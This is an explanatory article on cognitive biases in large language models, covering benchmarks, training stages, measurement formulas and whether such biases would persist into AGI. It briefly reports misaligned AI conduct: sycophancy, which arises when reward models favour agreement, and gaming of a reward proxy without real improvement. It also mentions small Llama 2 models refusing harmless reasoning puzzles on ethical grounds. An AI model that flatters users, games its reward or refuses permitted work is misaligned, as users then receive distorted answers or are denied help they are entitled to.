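# Cognitive biases in language models and whether they would persist into AGI

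## Cognitive biases, model training and the meaning of persistence

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a norm of judgement or choice, such as the rules of logic, the laws of probability or the requirement that preferences be consistent. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the notion in 1972, and psychologists have since catalogued many biases. For example, people give higher estimates after hearing an irrelevant high number, and they choose differently when the same options are described as losses instead of gains. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, a skill they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. When researchers put the psychologists' questions to these models, their answers also depart from the norms, sometimes in the same ways as people's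 answers and sometimes in different ways. Whether these biases would persist in far more capable systems, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), depends on what causes them and on what counts as the same bias.

"Bias" has other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. In most public discussion of AI, it means social prejudice, where a system treats some group of people worse than another. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) separates the two meanings. He ties the traditional study of algorithmic bias to unfairness, especially towards marginalised groups, and suggests that models may do better on cognitive bias. Benchmarks separate the two less carefully. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes stereotyping among its 30 biases, and *CogBias* (2026) measures how often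 a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, so an overall score from either benchmark partly reflects prejudice.

Bias also differs from random error. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, while one whose readings vary randomly around the true weight is noisy. Finally, in machine learning, "inductive bias" means the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond its data. If three points on a graph lie on a straight line, infinitely many curves also pass through them, and a learner that prefers the line has an inductive bias. A learner with no preference among these curves could not predict a fourth point. Every language model, including any future one, therefore has inductive biases, but it does not follow that every model must have cognitive biases.

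The table gives the biases that come up most often in work on language models, with the norm that each one breaks.

| Bias | What happens | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An estimate moves towards an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand | Irrelevant information should not change an estimate |
| Framing effect | A choice changes when the same options appear as gains instead of losses | Preferences should not depend on the description |
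| Base-rate neglect | A judgement about a particular case gives too little weight to how common something is | Bayes' rule |
| Conjunction fallacy | Someone judges two things together more probable than one of them alone | "A and B" can never be more probable than "A" |
| Content effect (belief bias) | Someone judges an argument valid because its conclusion is believable | Validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows |
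| Availability | Ease of recall stands in for frequency | Estimates should follow actual frequencies |
| Confirmation bias | Someone seeks or reads evidence so that it supports an existing belief | Evidence should count the same whichever way it points |
| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size | Expected utility, calculated on final wealth |
| Escalation of commitment | Someone goes on investing because of what they have already spent | Only future costs and benefits matter |
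| Motivated reasoning | Reasoning heads for a conclusion that someone wants for reasons other than its truth | Evidence alone should decide |
| Sycophancy | A model tells users what they seem to want to hear | The asker's opinion should not change the answer |

### Questions of belief and questions of preference

The norms in the table differ in kind. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, divide their test questions into those about beliefs and those about preferences. Belief questions have correct answers, set by Bayes' law for updating on new information, while answers to preference questions can usually be judged only by whether they are consistent with one another.

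Medical screening supplies the standard example of a belief question. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, describes a region where 1% of women have breast cancer. The test catches 90% of the cancers, and it also gives a positive result for 9% of the women who are healthy. A woman tests positive. How likely is it that she has cancer? By Bayes' rule:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.0090 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.09

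The calculation is easier with counts of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 women test positive, and 9 of them, or roughly 9%, have cancer.

Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists the question at the start of a training session, and 60% gave an answer between 80% and 90%. Their answers were close to the test's 90% detection rate and more or less ignored the 1% base rate, an error called base-rate neglect. Another 19% answered 1%, which ignores the test result instead. Because these errors go in opposite directions, a tally of wrong answers would not show which mistake a group tends to make. Gigerenzer then taught the gynaecologists to count whole people, and after the session 87% could do the calculation. He remarks that the format makes no difference to a computer program. That is surely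 true of a program that applies the formula, but a language model processes the question as text, and only testing the model can show whether the wording affects its answer.

The classic case for preferences comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Program A would save 200 people for certain, while Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Program A was the choice of 72%. A separate group of 155 read the same story with the same options described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose Program C, and 78% chose Program D.

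A and C are the same program, since if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are also the same gamble. Neither A nor D is a mistake in itself. A cautious person can defend choosing A, but should then choose C as well. Switching from A to D because "saved" has become "die" is hard to defend. The two groups were separate, so the experiment does not show any individual switching, but a gap of 50 percentage points between them is far too large to be due to chance.

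Economists often ask for more than this. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent attaches a value to each outcome, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The theory describes an idealised decision maker and not real people, as Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, point out. People can violate it even when no description has changed. In the 1981 experiments, 78% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Write u for the value of a prize and set the value of nothing at zero. Their choice then implies

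u(30) > 0.8 × u(45).

People who prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45 should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45, since both probabilities are simply multiplied by 0.25. But in another group that faced the second choice, 58% preferred the chance at $45.

Those choices are irrational by the standard of expected utility. But they are between two different pairs of gambles, and someone who puts a special value on certainty could stand by both. Tversky and Kahneman themselves consider it more fundamental that a choice not depend on how the options are described. Bini and colleagues judge language models' preference answers by expected utility, so an answer can fail their standard without the kind of contradiction found in the disease problem.

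### How developers train a language model

Training is the obvious place to look for the source of a language model's biases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two large stages, pretraining and post-training, which reward different things.

In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a vast body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding text) over all the text. This rewards only resemblance to what people wrote. If somebody wrote that a test catches 90% of cancers and so a woman with a positive result almost certainly has cancer, pretraining rewards the model for predicting that sentence, even though the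 conclusion doesn't follow. The text also includes statistics textbooks, so the objective alone does not determine which pattern a model will reproduce.

The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar, like a scraped web page. Tülu 3, which had gone through post-training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

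Post-training, in Lambert's account, uses three methods:

1. Instruction tuning continues the prediction of tokens, now on examples of instructions with good responses. It rewards resemblance to those responses.
2. Preference training works on whole responses. People, or other AI models, compare answers and say which is better, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Often a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' verdicts and stands in for them. Lambert calls its score a proxy at best, and a model can learn to score well on the proxy without becoming better. If raters happen to like agreement, then agreement earns reward, which is one way sycophancy could arise.
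3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sets tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and computer code, and rewards correct results. Developers rely on it heavily for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

With the last method, an automated checker can verify that a model answered 9% to the screening problem, but not that Program A is the right choice, because that problem has no right choice. A developer could in principle reward consistency across pairs of questions, but that differs from marking single answers. This kind of training might therefore reduce errors of belief more than inconsistent preferences. That is only a prediction from how the reward works, and the reward covers only the tasks that developers include.

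Real pipelines are more complicated than the list. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion, an extension to longer documents, and then the three kinds of post-training. For the largest version, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The midtraining text deliberately included instructions and worked-out reasoning, so the base model has already seen a good deal of what instruction tuning would teach it, and a bias that appears in it need not come from ordinary human writing. Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the source of a bias even harder to trace, because it rewards resemblance to the stronger model, including its errors.

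### Measuring a bias

Most studies present the same decision in two versions, a control and a treatment that adds or changes one irrelevant feature. In Malberg and colleagues' anchoring test, a marketing manager has to choose what share of a budget to allocate to promoting a new service package, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The only difference in the treatment version is an opening question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

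Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, takes 30 such pairs from that benchmark, asks each version ten times and computes a signed bias score:

s = k × (mean of treatment − mean of control) / (n − 1)

Each mean is over the numbers of the chosen options, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 if the human bias pushes answers up the scale and −1 if it pushes them down, so a positive s always means a shift in the same direction as the human bias. The score runs from −1 to +1.

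Suppose a model's mean answer is option 4.0 in the control version and 5.5 with the high anchor. On this scale, that is a rise from 30% of the budget to 45%. People also move up towards a high anchor, so k is +1 and s = 1.5 / 10 = 0.15. If the anchor had been low, k would have been −1 and the same rise would have scored −0.15. The absolute value of the score, |s|, is the model's susceptibility, which measures how far the irrelevant feature moved its answer in either direction.

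There are several ways to misread these numbers.

Scores are hard to compare across studies because the formulas differ. Malberg and colleagues divide the shift between two answers by the larger answer, while Kraishan divides it by the length of the scale. By Malberg and colleagues' formula, a move from 4.0 to 5.5 scores 1.5 / 5.5 = 0.27, and a move from 9.0 to 10.5 scores 0.14. Kraishan's formula gives 0.15 for both.

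Noise is another problem, because an absolute score cannot fall below zero and so random variation in either direction adds to it. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picked options at random. Its signed score averaged about zero, as it should, but its absolute score averaged 0.54, well above the average of about 0.35 for the 20 real models. Repeated sampling reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. If a model's answers on an 11-point scale vary by about one option, then with ten samples of each version |s| will average about 0.04 even when the model has no bias.

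The score also measures only whether an answer changes between versions of a question. A model that gives 85% as its answer to both versions of a screening question gets a perfect score of zero, even though both answers are badly wrong. Evaluating answers to belief questions therefore also requires comparing them with the truth.

Kraishan argues that the added feature is irrelevant because the two versions carry the same decision-relevant information by construction. That may be true, but somebody who asks whether you plan to spend more than 87% may be hinting that 87% is a sensible figure, and taking the hint is not obviously irrational. Thorstad offers defences of this general sort for three alleged biases of language models, including anchoring in code generation, but not for framing in the disease problem, where he accepts that the effect is real and undesirable. That distinction seems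 right, because the two wordings of the disease problem describe identical outcomes, whereas an anchor might carry information about the answer.

### AGI and what "persist" could mean

Here, AGI means a system that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), instead require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. The choice of definition affects whether existing systems count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems in a 2025 study fell short of the psychological-test standard because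 their abilities were so uneven, with long-term memory a prominent weakness.

None of these definitions requires freedom from bias. Gigerenzer's gynaecologists were well-educated, skilled adults, and most of them got the screening question wrong by a factor of about nine. A system could match people on every task and also share their errors. Requiring it to match *skilled* people does rule out some errors, since a system that could never work through a base-rate problem would not equal a competent statistician. The requirement rules out much less inconsistency in preferences, because many capable people have inconsistent preferences.

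Whether a given bias would persist is an open question, with three possible outcomes. The bias may vanish, in which case the irrelevant feature stops mattering, s and |s| both fall to about zero apart from noise, and answers to belief questions are also correct. It may stay in its human form, with s clearly above zero. Or the susceptibility may stay while its direction or kind changes. The direction changes if a new wording still moves the model's choice, but the opposite way from people's. The kind changes if the model stops responding to anchors and starts responding to something else, such as an option's position in the list. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in half their tests because earlier work had shown that option order sways language models.

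If a study measures only whether a model makes the same errors as people, a reversed bias will look like one that has disappeared. The seven models Kraishan tested showed the human pattern on anchoring but the reverse on framing, where the mean score was −0.34, although five test items per bias is weak evidence. Bini and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying answers as rational, human-like or neither. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on a model's advice. A health ministry that knows people take more risks when outcomes are described as deaths might adjust its advisers' recommendations towards caution. If the adviser is a model that becomes more cautious when it reads such descriptions, the same adjustment makes the advice worse.

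## Psychology tests given to language models

Researchers began giving psychology experiments to language models soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published the best-known early series in 2023, with GPT-3 in place of a human participant. One task was the Linda problem, the standard test for the conjunction fallacy. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. GPT-3 made the same mistake. It did as well as people or better on other tasks, but small changes to the wording could make its performance much worse. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain that this is likely because GPT-3's training text included the original problems.

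Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models, like people, show the content effect, reasoning better about believable situations than about unrealistic or abstract ones. For example, people tend to accept arguments like "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers," whose conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), Talboy and Fuller tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard in two sessions six months apart and reported several of the classic biases, including the framing effect.

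These experiments tested a few models, mostly on famous questions. They showed that the effects could occur, but not how common they were.

### The large batteries

Malberg and colleagues took a chart of 188 named biases and selected the 30 testable ones discussed most often in management publications. For each bias, they wrote a pair of templates with gaps, which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, filled in to suit 200 invented business situations, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether a drug should go on to Phase 3 trials. Five versions of each combination of bias and situation made 30,000 tests. The researchers ran these on 20 models from eight developers, with sizes from about 1 billion to more than 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model could reason freely before choosing an option. The researchers checked 300 tests by hand and found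 flaws in three.

All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models, and most of the average scores were in the human direction. The highest average, 0.54, was for information bias, which is wanting more information even when it could not affect the decision. Framing averaged 0.41 and anchoring 0.39. On two biases, the models scored strongly in the opposite direction. People tend to prefer things as they are (status quo bias) and to sell investments that have risen while holding those that have fallen (the disposition effect). In both tests the models leaned towards change.

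The averages hide a difference between biases that nearly every model shares and biases that depend on the model. All the models with a legible framing score fell between 0.29 and 0.53 except the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, which failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. Scores for the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow the majority, ranged from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a bias varies that much between models of the same period, something in how developers build or train them must be able to introduce or remove it.

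In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates, filled the gaps in each in 25 ways, and posed every scenario at five levels of detail, which produced more than 2.8 million answers. They recorded how often each model gave the answer that counted as biased, without a control version for comparison.

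The reported average rate of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to 57.3% for the worst, the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. A model that picked at random between two options would give the biased answer half the time. A score of 57% is close to that, so it provides little evidence about whether the smallest models share any human tendency.

Tests on newer models are smaller. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) covers models acting as "digital twins", which answer a questionnaire as a particular real person would. Of 16 effects found in the human sample, Google's Gemma-4-31B reproduced 5, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, and four other models reproduced 6 or 7. On questions like the Linda problem, Imannezhad and colleagues found that GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people (cited in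 *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, 2026).

The table puts the main results side by side. The percentages for Knipper and colleagues are averages over their five levels of detail.

| Bias | Malberg and colleagues, average score | Knipper and colleagues, biased answers | Tests from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | 37% | Human direction in all seven of Kraishan's models |
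| Framing | +0.41 | 47% | Reversed in Kraishan's models; absent in the DeepSeek twins |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | 40% (scored as "prospect theory") | Opposite to people in Kraishan's models |
| Availability | below +0.25 | 17% | Absent in Kraishan's models |
| Confirmation bias | below +0.25 | 12% | Opposite to people in Kraishan's models |
| Escalation of commitment (sunk cost) | below +0.25 | not tested | Opposite to people in Kraishan's models and in every twin but V4-Flash |
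| Representativeness | not tested | 53% | no figure |
| Conjunction fallacy | not tested | not tested | 18.8% for GPT-5, 58.5% for people |

Anchoring is the only bias in the table with results in the same direction in every column. Lou and Sun (2026), whom *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* also cites, found that it persisted in the stronger GPT models. Confirmation bias and availability are weak nearly everywhere.

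The results for framing are contradictory. Malberg and colleagues found a clearly positive average score, while Kraishan, who took his items from their benchmark, found a clearly negative one. The newer models may behave differently, but the small number of items and the different formula could also explain the change. The digital twins gave a third result: the DeepSeek models were equally cautious whether the question described gains or losses.

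Two unrelated 2026 studies of sunk costs found that past spending made most of the newer models less likely to continue a project, whereas it tends to make people more likely to continue. Nobody has shown why. The models may be overcorrecting, which would still be a bias. Writers who mention sunk costs usually do so to warn against them, so a model trained on many such warnings might abandon a project as soon as the question mentions past spending.

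### Errors that people don't usually make

Tests built around known human biases mostly find those biases. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi looked at whole answers instead. They posed twelve problems, mainly from Kahneman and Tversky, to seven models from 2023, repeating each problem ten times per model. They recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it was human-like, counting an error as human-like only if it matched the known bias.

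GPT-4 did best, giving a correct answer with sound reasoning 69% of the time. It made the typical human error in 4% of its answers and other errors in 15%. GPT-3.5 made the human error most often, in 22% of its answers, but made other errors in 44%. Across the seven models, only about a fifth of all wrong answers were the typical human error. The three versions of Meta's Llama 2 made many of the other errors, but excluding them raises the share only to about 30%.

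Some of these answers would be strange from a person. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the last door. Switching wins two times out of three, but people tend to think it makes no difference because the two remaining doors seem equally likely to win. Llama 2 7B stated that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, then concluded that it didn't matter. In another problem, Bard correctly worked out that two letters needed turning over but gave only one of them as its answer. The largest Llama 2 gave no answer in 42% of cases. The smaller versions mostly refused on ethical grounds, which reveals nothing about their judgement, until the researchers removed a default instruction about being safe and respectful.

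Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi regard inconsistency as a further kind of irrationality, since the same model could solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz (2024), in *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making*, found similar inconsistency in Llama 3.1, which sometimes gave answer A and then argued for B. Comparing this with people is not quite fair, because psychologists usually ask each participant a question only once and don't learn how often that person would answer differently on another try. Chatbots are also designed to choose each word with some randomness, and both studies left that setting unchanged. Turning the randomness off, as Malberg and colleagues did, would remove some of the inconsistency.

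These results can be consistent with those from the large batteries, where most biases ran in the human direction. When researchers compare the average answers to two versions of a question, errors in opposite directions cancel out and a consistent bias remains. Most of a model's errors can therefore be unlike human ones even if it has a small, consistent bias in the human direction. Developers who wanted to predict a future model's mistakes would need to measure both, because more training in reasoning might remove the inconsistent errors and leave the bias.

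Sensitivity to the order of the options also complicates the measurement. A model that always picks the first option will give the same answer to both versions of a question if both list the options in the same order, so it will appear to have no cognitive bias. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order in half the tests, which prevents a tendency to pick the first option from being mistaken for a tendency to pick high or low numbers. But reversing the order can't show what the model would have chosen based on the content.

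### Memorised problems and changed wording

The Linda problem and the disease problem appear in many textbooks, along with the right answers and the mistakes people make. A model that answers them correctly may have learned to reason about probability, or it may only recognise the problems. A model could also appear biased because it recalls what most participants chose and repeats it. Binz and Schulz found that small rewordings made GPT-3 perform worse, as one would expect if it relied on recognition. Familiarity could also explain any other result based on the classic problem texts, including Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's.

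The obvious remedy is to write new items, and both large batteries do this. Malberg and colleagues' questions about marketing budgets and clinical trials are not in any textbook. However, GPT-4o wrote the details and was also tested on them. Malberg and colleagues acknowledge that this might favour GPT-4o, but they expect the effect to be small because the templates leave little room for it. Knipper and colleagues avoided the problem by not using language models to write their items. In both batteries, though, the anchoring questions have the same structure as those used since the 1970s, and a capable model may recognise it under a different story.

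Neither battery includes human answers to its new questions, so the "human direction" in these studies comes from older experiments with other materials. When a model's answer doesn't shift, people's answers to the same question might not have shifted either. The digital-twin study has less of this problem because each of its 16 effects had appeared in a real sample of people.

Knipper and colleagues also measured how much the prompt's wording matters when the decision in each scenario stays the same. They used five levels of prompt detail. The first was a bare question, and higher levels restated the task, listed steps to follow, described a good answer and finally added true background information. Biased answers on the availability questions fell from 28% at the first level to 13% at the fourth. Biased answers on overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character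 and overlook their circumstances, rose from 33% at the first level to 48% at the third.

Any single score for a model's bias depends on the style of question as well as the model. This makes comparisons less reliable between studies that word their questions differently. It is less of a problem when a study compares two matched versions of a question, since the style should affect both equally. Knipper and colleagues' design has no matched pair, so its results are more vulnerable to the effects of question style.

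### Models that play a biased person

A base model may well continue the text of a psychology experiment with the typical participant's answer. A post-trained model can also play a role when prompted. Saeedi and colleagues told their three models to act as a human participant in a social experiment. A model that then answers as a typical human would is following its instructions, so its answer is hard to call an error of judgement.

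The digital twins show that instructing a model to imitate people is not enough to produce their biases. One of the 16 experiments tested probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time and green 30%, the best strategy is to guess red every time, but many people sometimes guess green to match the proportions. Only 30% of the human sample chose the best strategy, while every model did, even though each was told to imitate a particular person. This does not mean that the biases models do show are their own, because a model might imitate one bias well and another poorly.

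A better test would change what there is to imitate. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes such a test, in which GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B read invented results from studies of people and then made their own choices. The invented participants were strongly averse to losses in half the sessions and gain seeking, the opposite leaning, in the other half. The reported sample was sometimes large and sometimes small and unreliable. Each model completed 100 sessions for each combination of result and sample size, making 800 sessions in all. A model with a settled aversion to losses would make similar choices after reading either result, while a model that copies would follow whichever result it had read. If it copied without judgement, it would follow a small sample as readily as a large one.

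If a bias is a failure of reasoning, better reasoning should reduce it. But if the model is acting out the bias, a more capable model might do so more accurately, and would stop only when the prompt or the training no longer called for it.

### When the "error" is a sensible answer

Some test questions have the wrong answer marked as right. One of Knipper and colleagues' examples of representativeness bias describes an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and boots and the other dress trousers and a shirt, and asks which is the therapist. Choosing the person in the shirt counts as biased because either could be the therapist, but clothes are evidence. If electricians wear overalls ten times as often as therapists do, and both wear dress trousers equally often, the odds are ten to one that the person in overalls is the electrician. In the classic experiments on representativeness,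 people went wrong because they ignored how common each occupation was. Here there is exactly one of each, and the clothes are the only evidence. For this bias, 53% of answers were counted as biased, the highest rate of the eight biases, but many of them were probably good guesses.

Saeedi and colleagues' framing question has a different fault, which is that its two versions are not equivalent. They asked models whether they would support an experimental medicine that would save 300 out of 800 patients, or one that would kill 500 out of 800. GPT-4o gave contradictory answers to the two versions in 57% of cases, Google's Gemma 2 in 74% and Llama 3.1 in 85%. In the disease problem, the disease kills people in both versions. Here, the medicine kills them in the second version, and a doctor could reasonably reject a medicine that kills 500 patients but prescribe one that fails to save them.

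Thorstad has developed this kind of objection most fully, in a paper subtitled "Cautious optimism meets anti-Panglossian meliorism". The optimism is the view that many alleged biases turn out, on inspection, to be reasonable or not to exist. Anti-Panglossian meliorism is the view that some errors are real and call for improvement. The name refers to Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. According to Thorstad, psychologists and philosophers who study bounded rationality (how well one can reason with limited time, knowledge and computing power) already take both attitudes to human biases, and he extends them to language models.

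A later version of the paper, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, has the subtitle "A vindicatory approach" and sets out three cases in detail. It first explains what it means to accuse a language model of cognitive bias, since many philosophers doubt that norms of reasoning apply to language models at all. Thorstad holds that a model shows a cognitive bias if the same output would count as one in a person. Anything that excuses a person should then excuse a model in the same position.

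His first case is the Wason selection task. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule "If a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other." The logical choice is the ace and the seven, because only an ace paired with something other than a two would break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people choose these, and most turn over the ace and the two. Dasgupta and colleagues gave versions of this task to Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. It made the logical choice at most about half the time, and under 20% of the time in many conditions. Like people, it tended to turn over the card named in the second half of the rule.

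Thorstad draws on the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who defend the human answer. They argue that few rules outside the laboratory hold without exception, and that people usually want to know whether two things are connected. On this reading, people are trying to decide whether aces always go with twos or are unrelated to them. The best card to turn is the one expected to reduce that uncertainty most.

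A small calculation shows how this changes the answer. Suppose that 10% of cards have an ace on the letter side and 20% have a two on the number side, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Turning the two would reveal an ace half the time if the rule holds, and 10% of the time if the sides are unrelated. Turning the seven would never reveal an ace if the rule holds, and would do so 10% of the time otherwise. Finding an ace behind the seven would settle the matter, but it seldom happens. Measured in bits, the standard unit of information, the expected gains are:

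- ace: 0.61
- two: 0.15
- seven: 0.05
- king: 0.01

The ace and the two rank highest, and people also choose them most often. This ranking depends on both properties being rare, which Oaksford and Chater argue is a reasonable assumption for most everyday rules.

Thorstad adds that this defence fits language models better than people, because the models are built to handle probabilities and can also learn the logical reading quickly. After five rounds of practice, Chinchilla's choices moved much closer to the logical ones, and its belief bias in another reasoning task almost vanished. Thorstad seems right about the model's abilities, but this doesn't fully answer the charge of bias. A user who asks whether an argument is valid wants to know whether the conclusion follows. If the model answers according to whether the conclusion is believable, the user gets a wrong answer, even if the model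 could have answered correctly after some practice.

The second case concerns availability bias. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, including "negative" for drugs that do not interact. In the training data, 85.2% of the examples were negative. They then replaced all the medical terms with "N/A". They argued that an unbiased model, with no information about the drugs, should choose each category 20% of the time, and they counted any departure from 20% as availability bias. After training on all 25,296 examples, GPT-3 labelled 72% of the altered descriptions negative, 52 percentage points above the unbiased rate.

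Thorstad replies that a model that has learned that most drug pairs do not interact should guess "negative" when it has no other information. This is correct use of a base rate, and if anything 72% is too low. He adds that the 20% standard depends on an arbitrary number of labels. If the four kinds of interaction shared one label, an "unbiased" model would have to guess "negative" half the time. This is the most convincing of his three cases, but one of Lin and Ng's figures does not fit it. With only 100 training examples, GPT-3 called nearly 98% of the blanks negative, 77.7 points above the 20% standard. That is also well above the true rate, so it can't be defended as good use of evidence.

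In the third case, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt looked for anchoring in models that write computer code. Before each programming problem, they inserted a function that began like the correct solution and then went wrong. The models solved fewer problems and often copied the faulty lines. Thorstad objects that the inserted code was relevant, since it resembled the right answer and contained part of it. Programmers also rarely give a coding assistant misleading code on purpose, so a model has good reason to treat the code it receives as helpful. Proving a bias would require showing that the models relied on the code more than was justified, which Jones and Steinhardt did not try to do.

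In the earlier version, Thorstad accepted the framing effects that Talboy and Fuller found. The later version has no case study on framing. In it, Thorstad lists framing, base-rate neglect and confirmation bias among the allegations that future work should examine, and warns that the paper's strategies will not work against all of them.

He also repeats a more general argument, which he credits to Dasgupta and colleagues. If people and language models make the same apparent mistake despite being built so differently, perhaps it isn't a mistake, because different reasoners are more likely to agree on a good solution than on an error. This reasoning depends on the two being independent, but language models learn from what people write and could have picked up the mistake that way. The argument would be much stronger if it concerned a system that had never learned from human text.

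Matched controls are the best reply to Thorstad's doubts about anchoring, because they can show whether a model gives a number more weight than it deserves. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* describes a design in which the same number comes either from a reliable source or from a random generator. A sensible reasoner should use the number in the first situation and ignore it in the second. The strength of the pull is given by an anchoring index, which compares the gap between two estimates with the gap between the anchors that preceded them. On a logarithmic scale it is

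index = (ln E_high − ln E_low) / (ln A_high − ln A_low),

where A is the anchor and E the estimate that follows it. An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. If anchors of 100 and 10,000 lead to estimates of 500 and 2,000, the index is ln 4 / ln 100, or about 0.30. Suppose a model scores 0.30 when the numbers come from a reliable source and close to 0 when they are random. Then it has been taking hints, and Thorstad is right about it. If it scores 0.30 both times, its answers contain a real anchoring bias, since nobody can learn anything about the answer from a random number.

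The same study separates three things that earlier tests of status quo bias often combined: a label marking one option as the current state, an answer that is already filled in, and a suggestion that somebody endorses the option. An endorsement can be good evidence, but a label alone usually is not. These controls do not fully solve the problem of memorisation. Tversky and Kahneman's original anchoring experiment used a spinning wheel to produce the anchor, so a model that reads about a random generator just before making an estimate may recognise the experiment and be less influenced by the anchor than if it had not been pointed out.

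## Smaller and larger, older and newer models compared

Bias has not fallen steadily as language models have improved, which makes it hard to extrapolate to AGI. In one series of ten OpenAI models, a typical human error became more common as the models grew and then almost vanished. In a later comparison of four model families, errors of belief decreased in more capable models, while human-like inconsistencies in preference increased.

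### Intuitive errors before and after ChatGPT

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in area every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake on day 47, though the tempting answer is day 24.

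The researchers used 150 new variants of these puzzles to make memorised answers less useful. They tested models ranging from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, as well as 455 people. Some of the results are below; curie is a smaller version of GPT-3, and davinci-003 is a larger one.

| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
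| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smallest models rarely made the human error because they rarely understood the question. GPT-1 answered one puzzle with "a lot". To fall for the trap, a model must be able to see the easy sum and do it, and davinci-003 could. It could also do the arithmetic needed for the right answer. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), reports that davinci-003 got all the bat-and-ball puzzles right when the phrase "more than" was removed. It also reports high rates of intuitive answers in two models from other developers, 56% for BLOOM and 63% for Meta's LLaMA.

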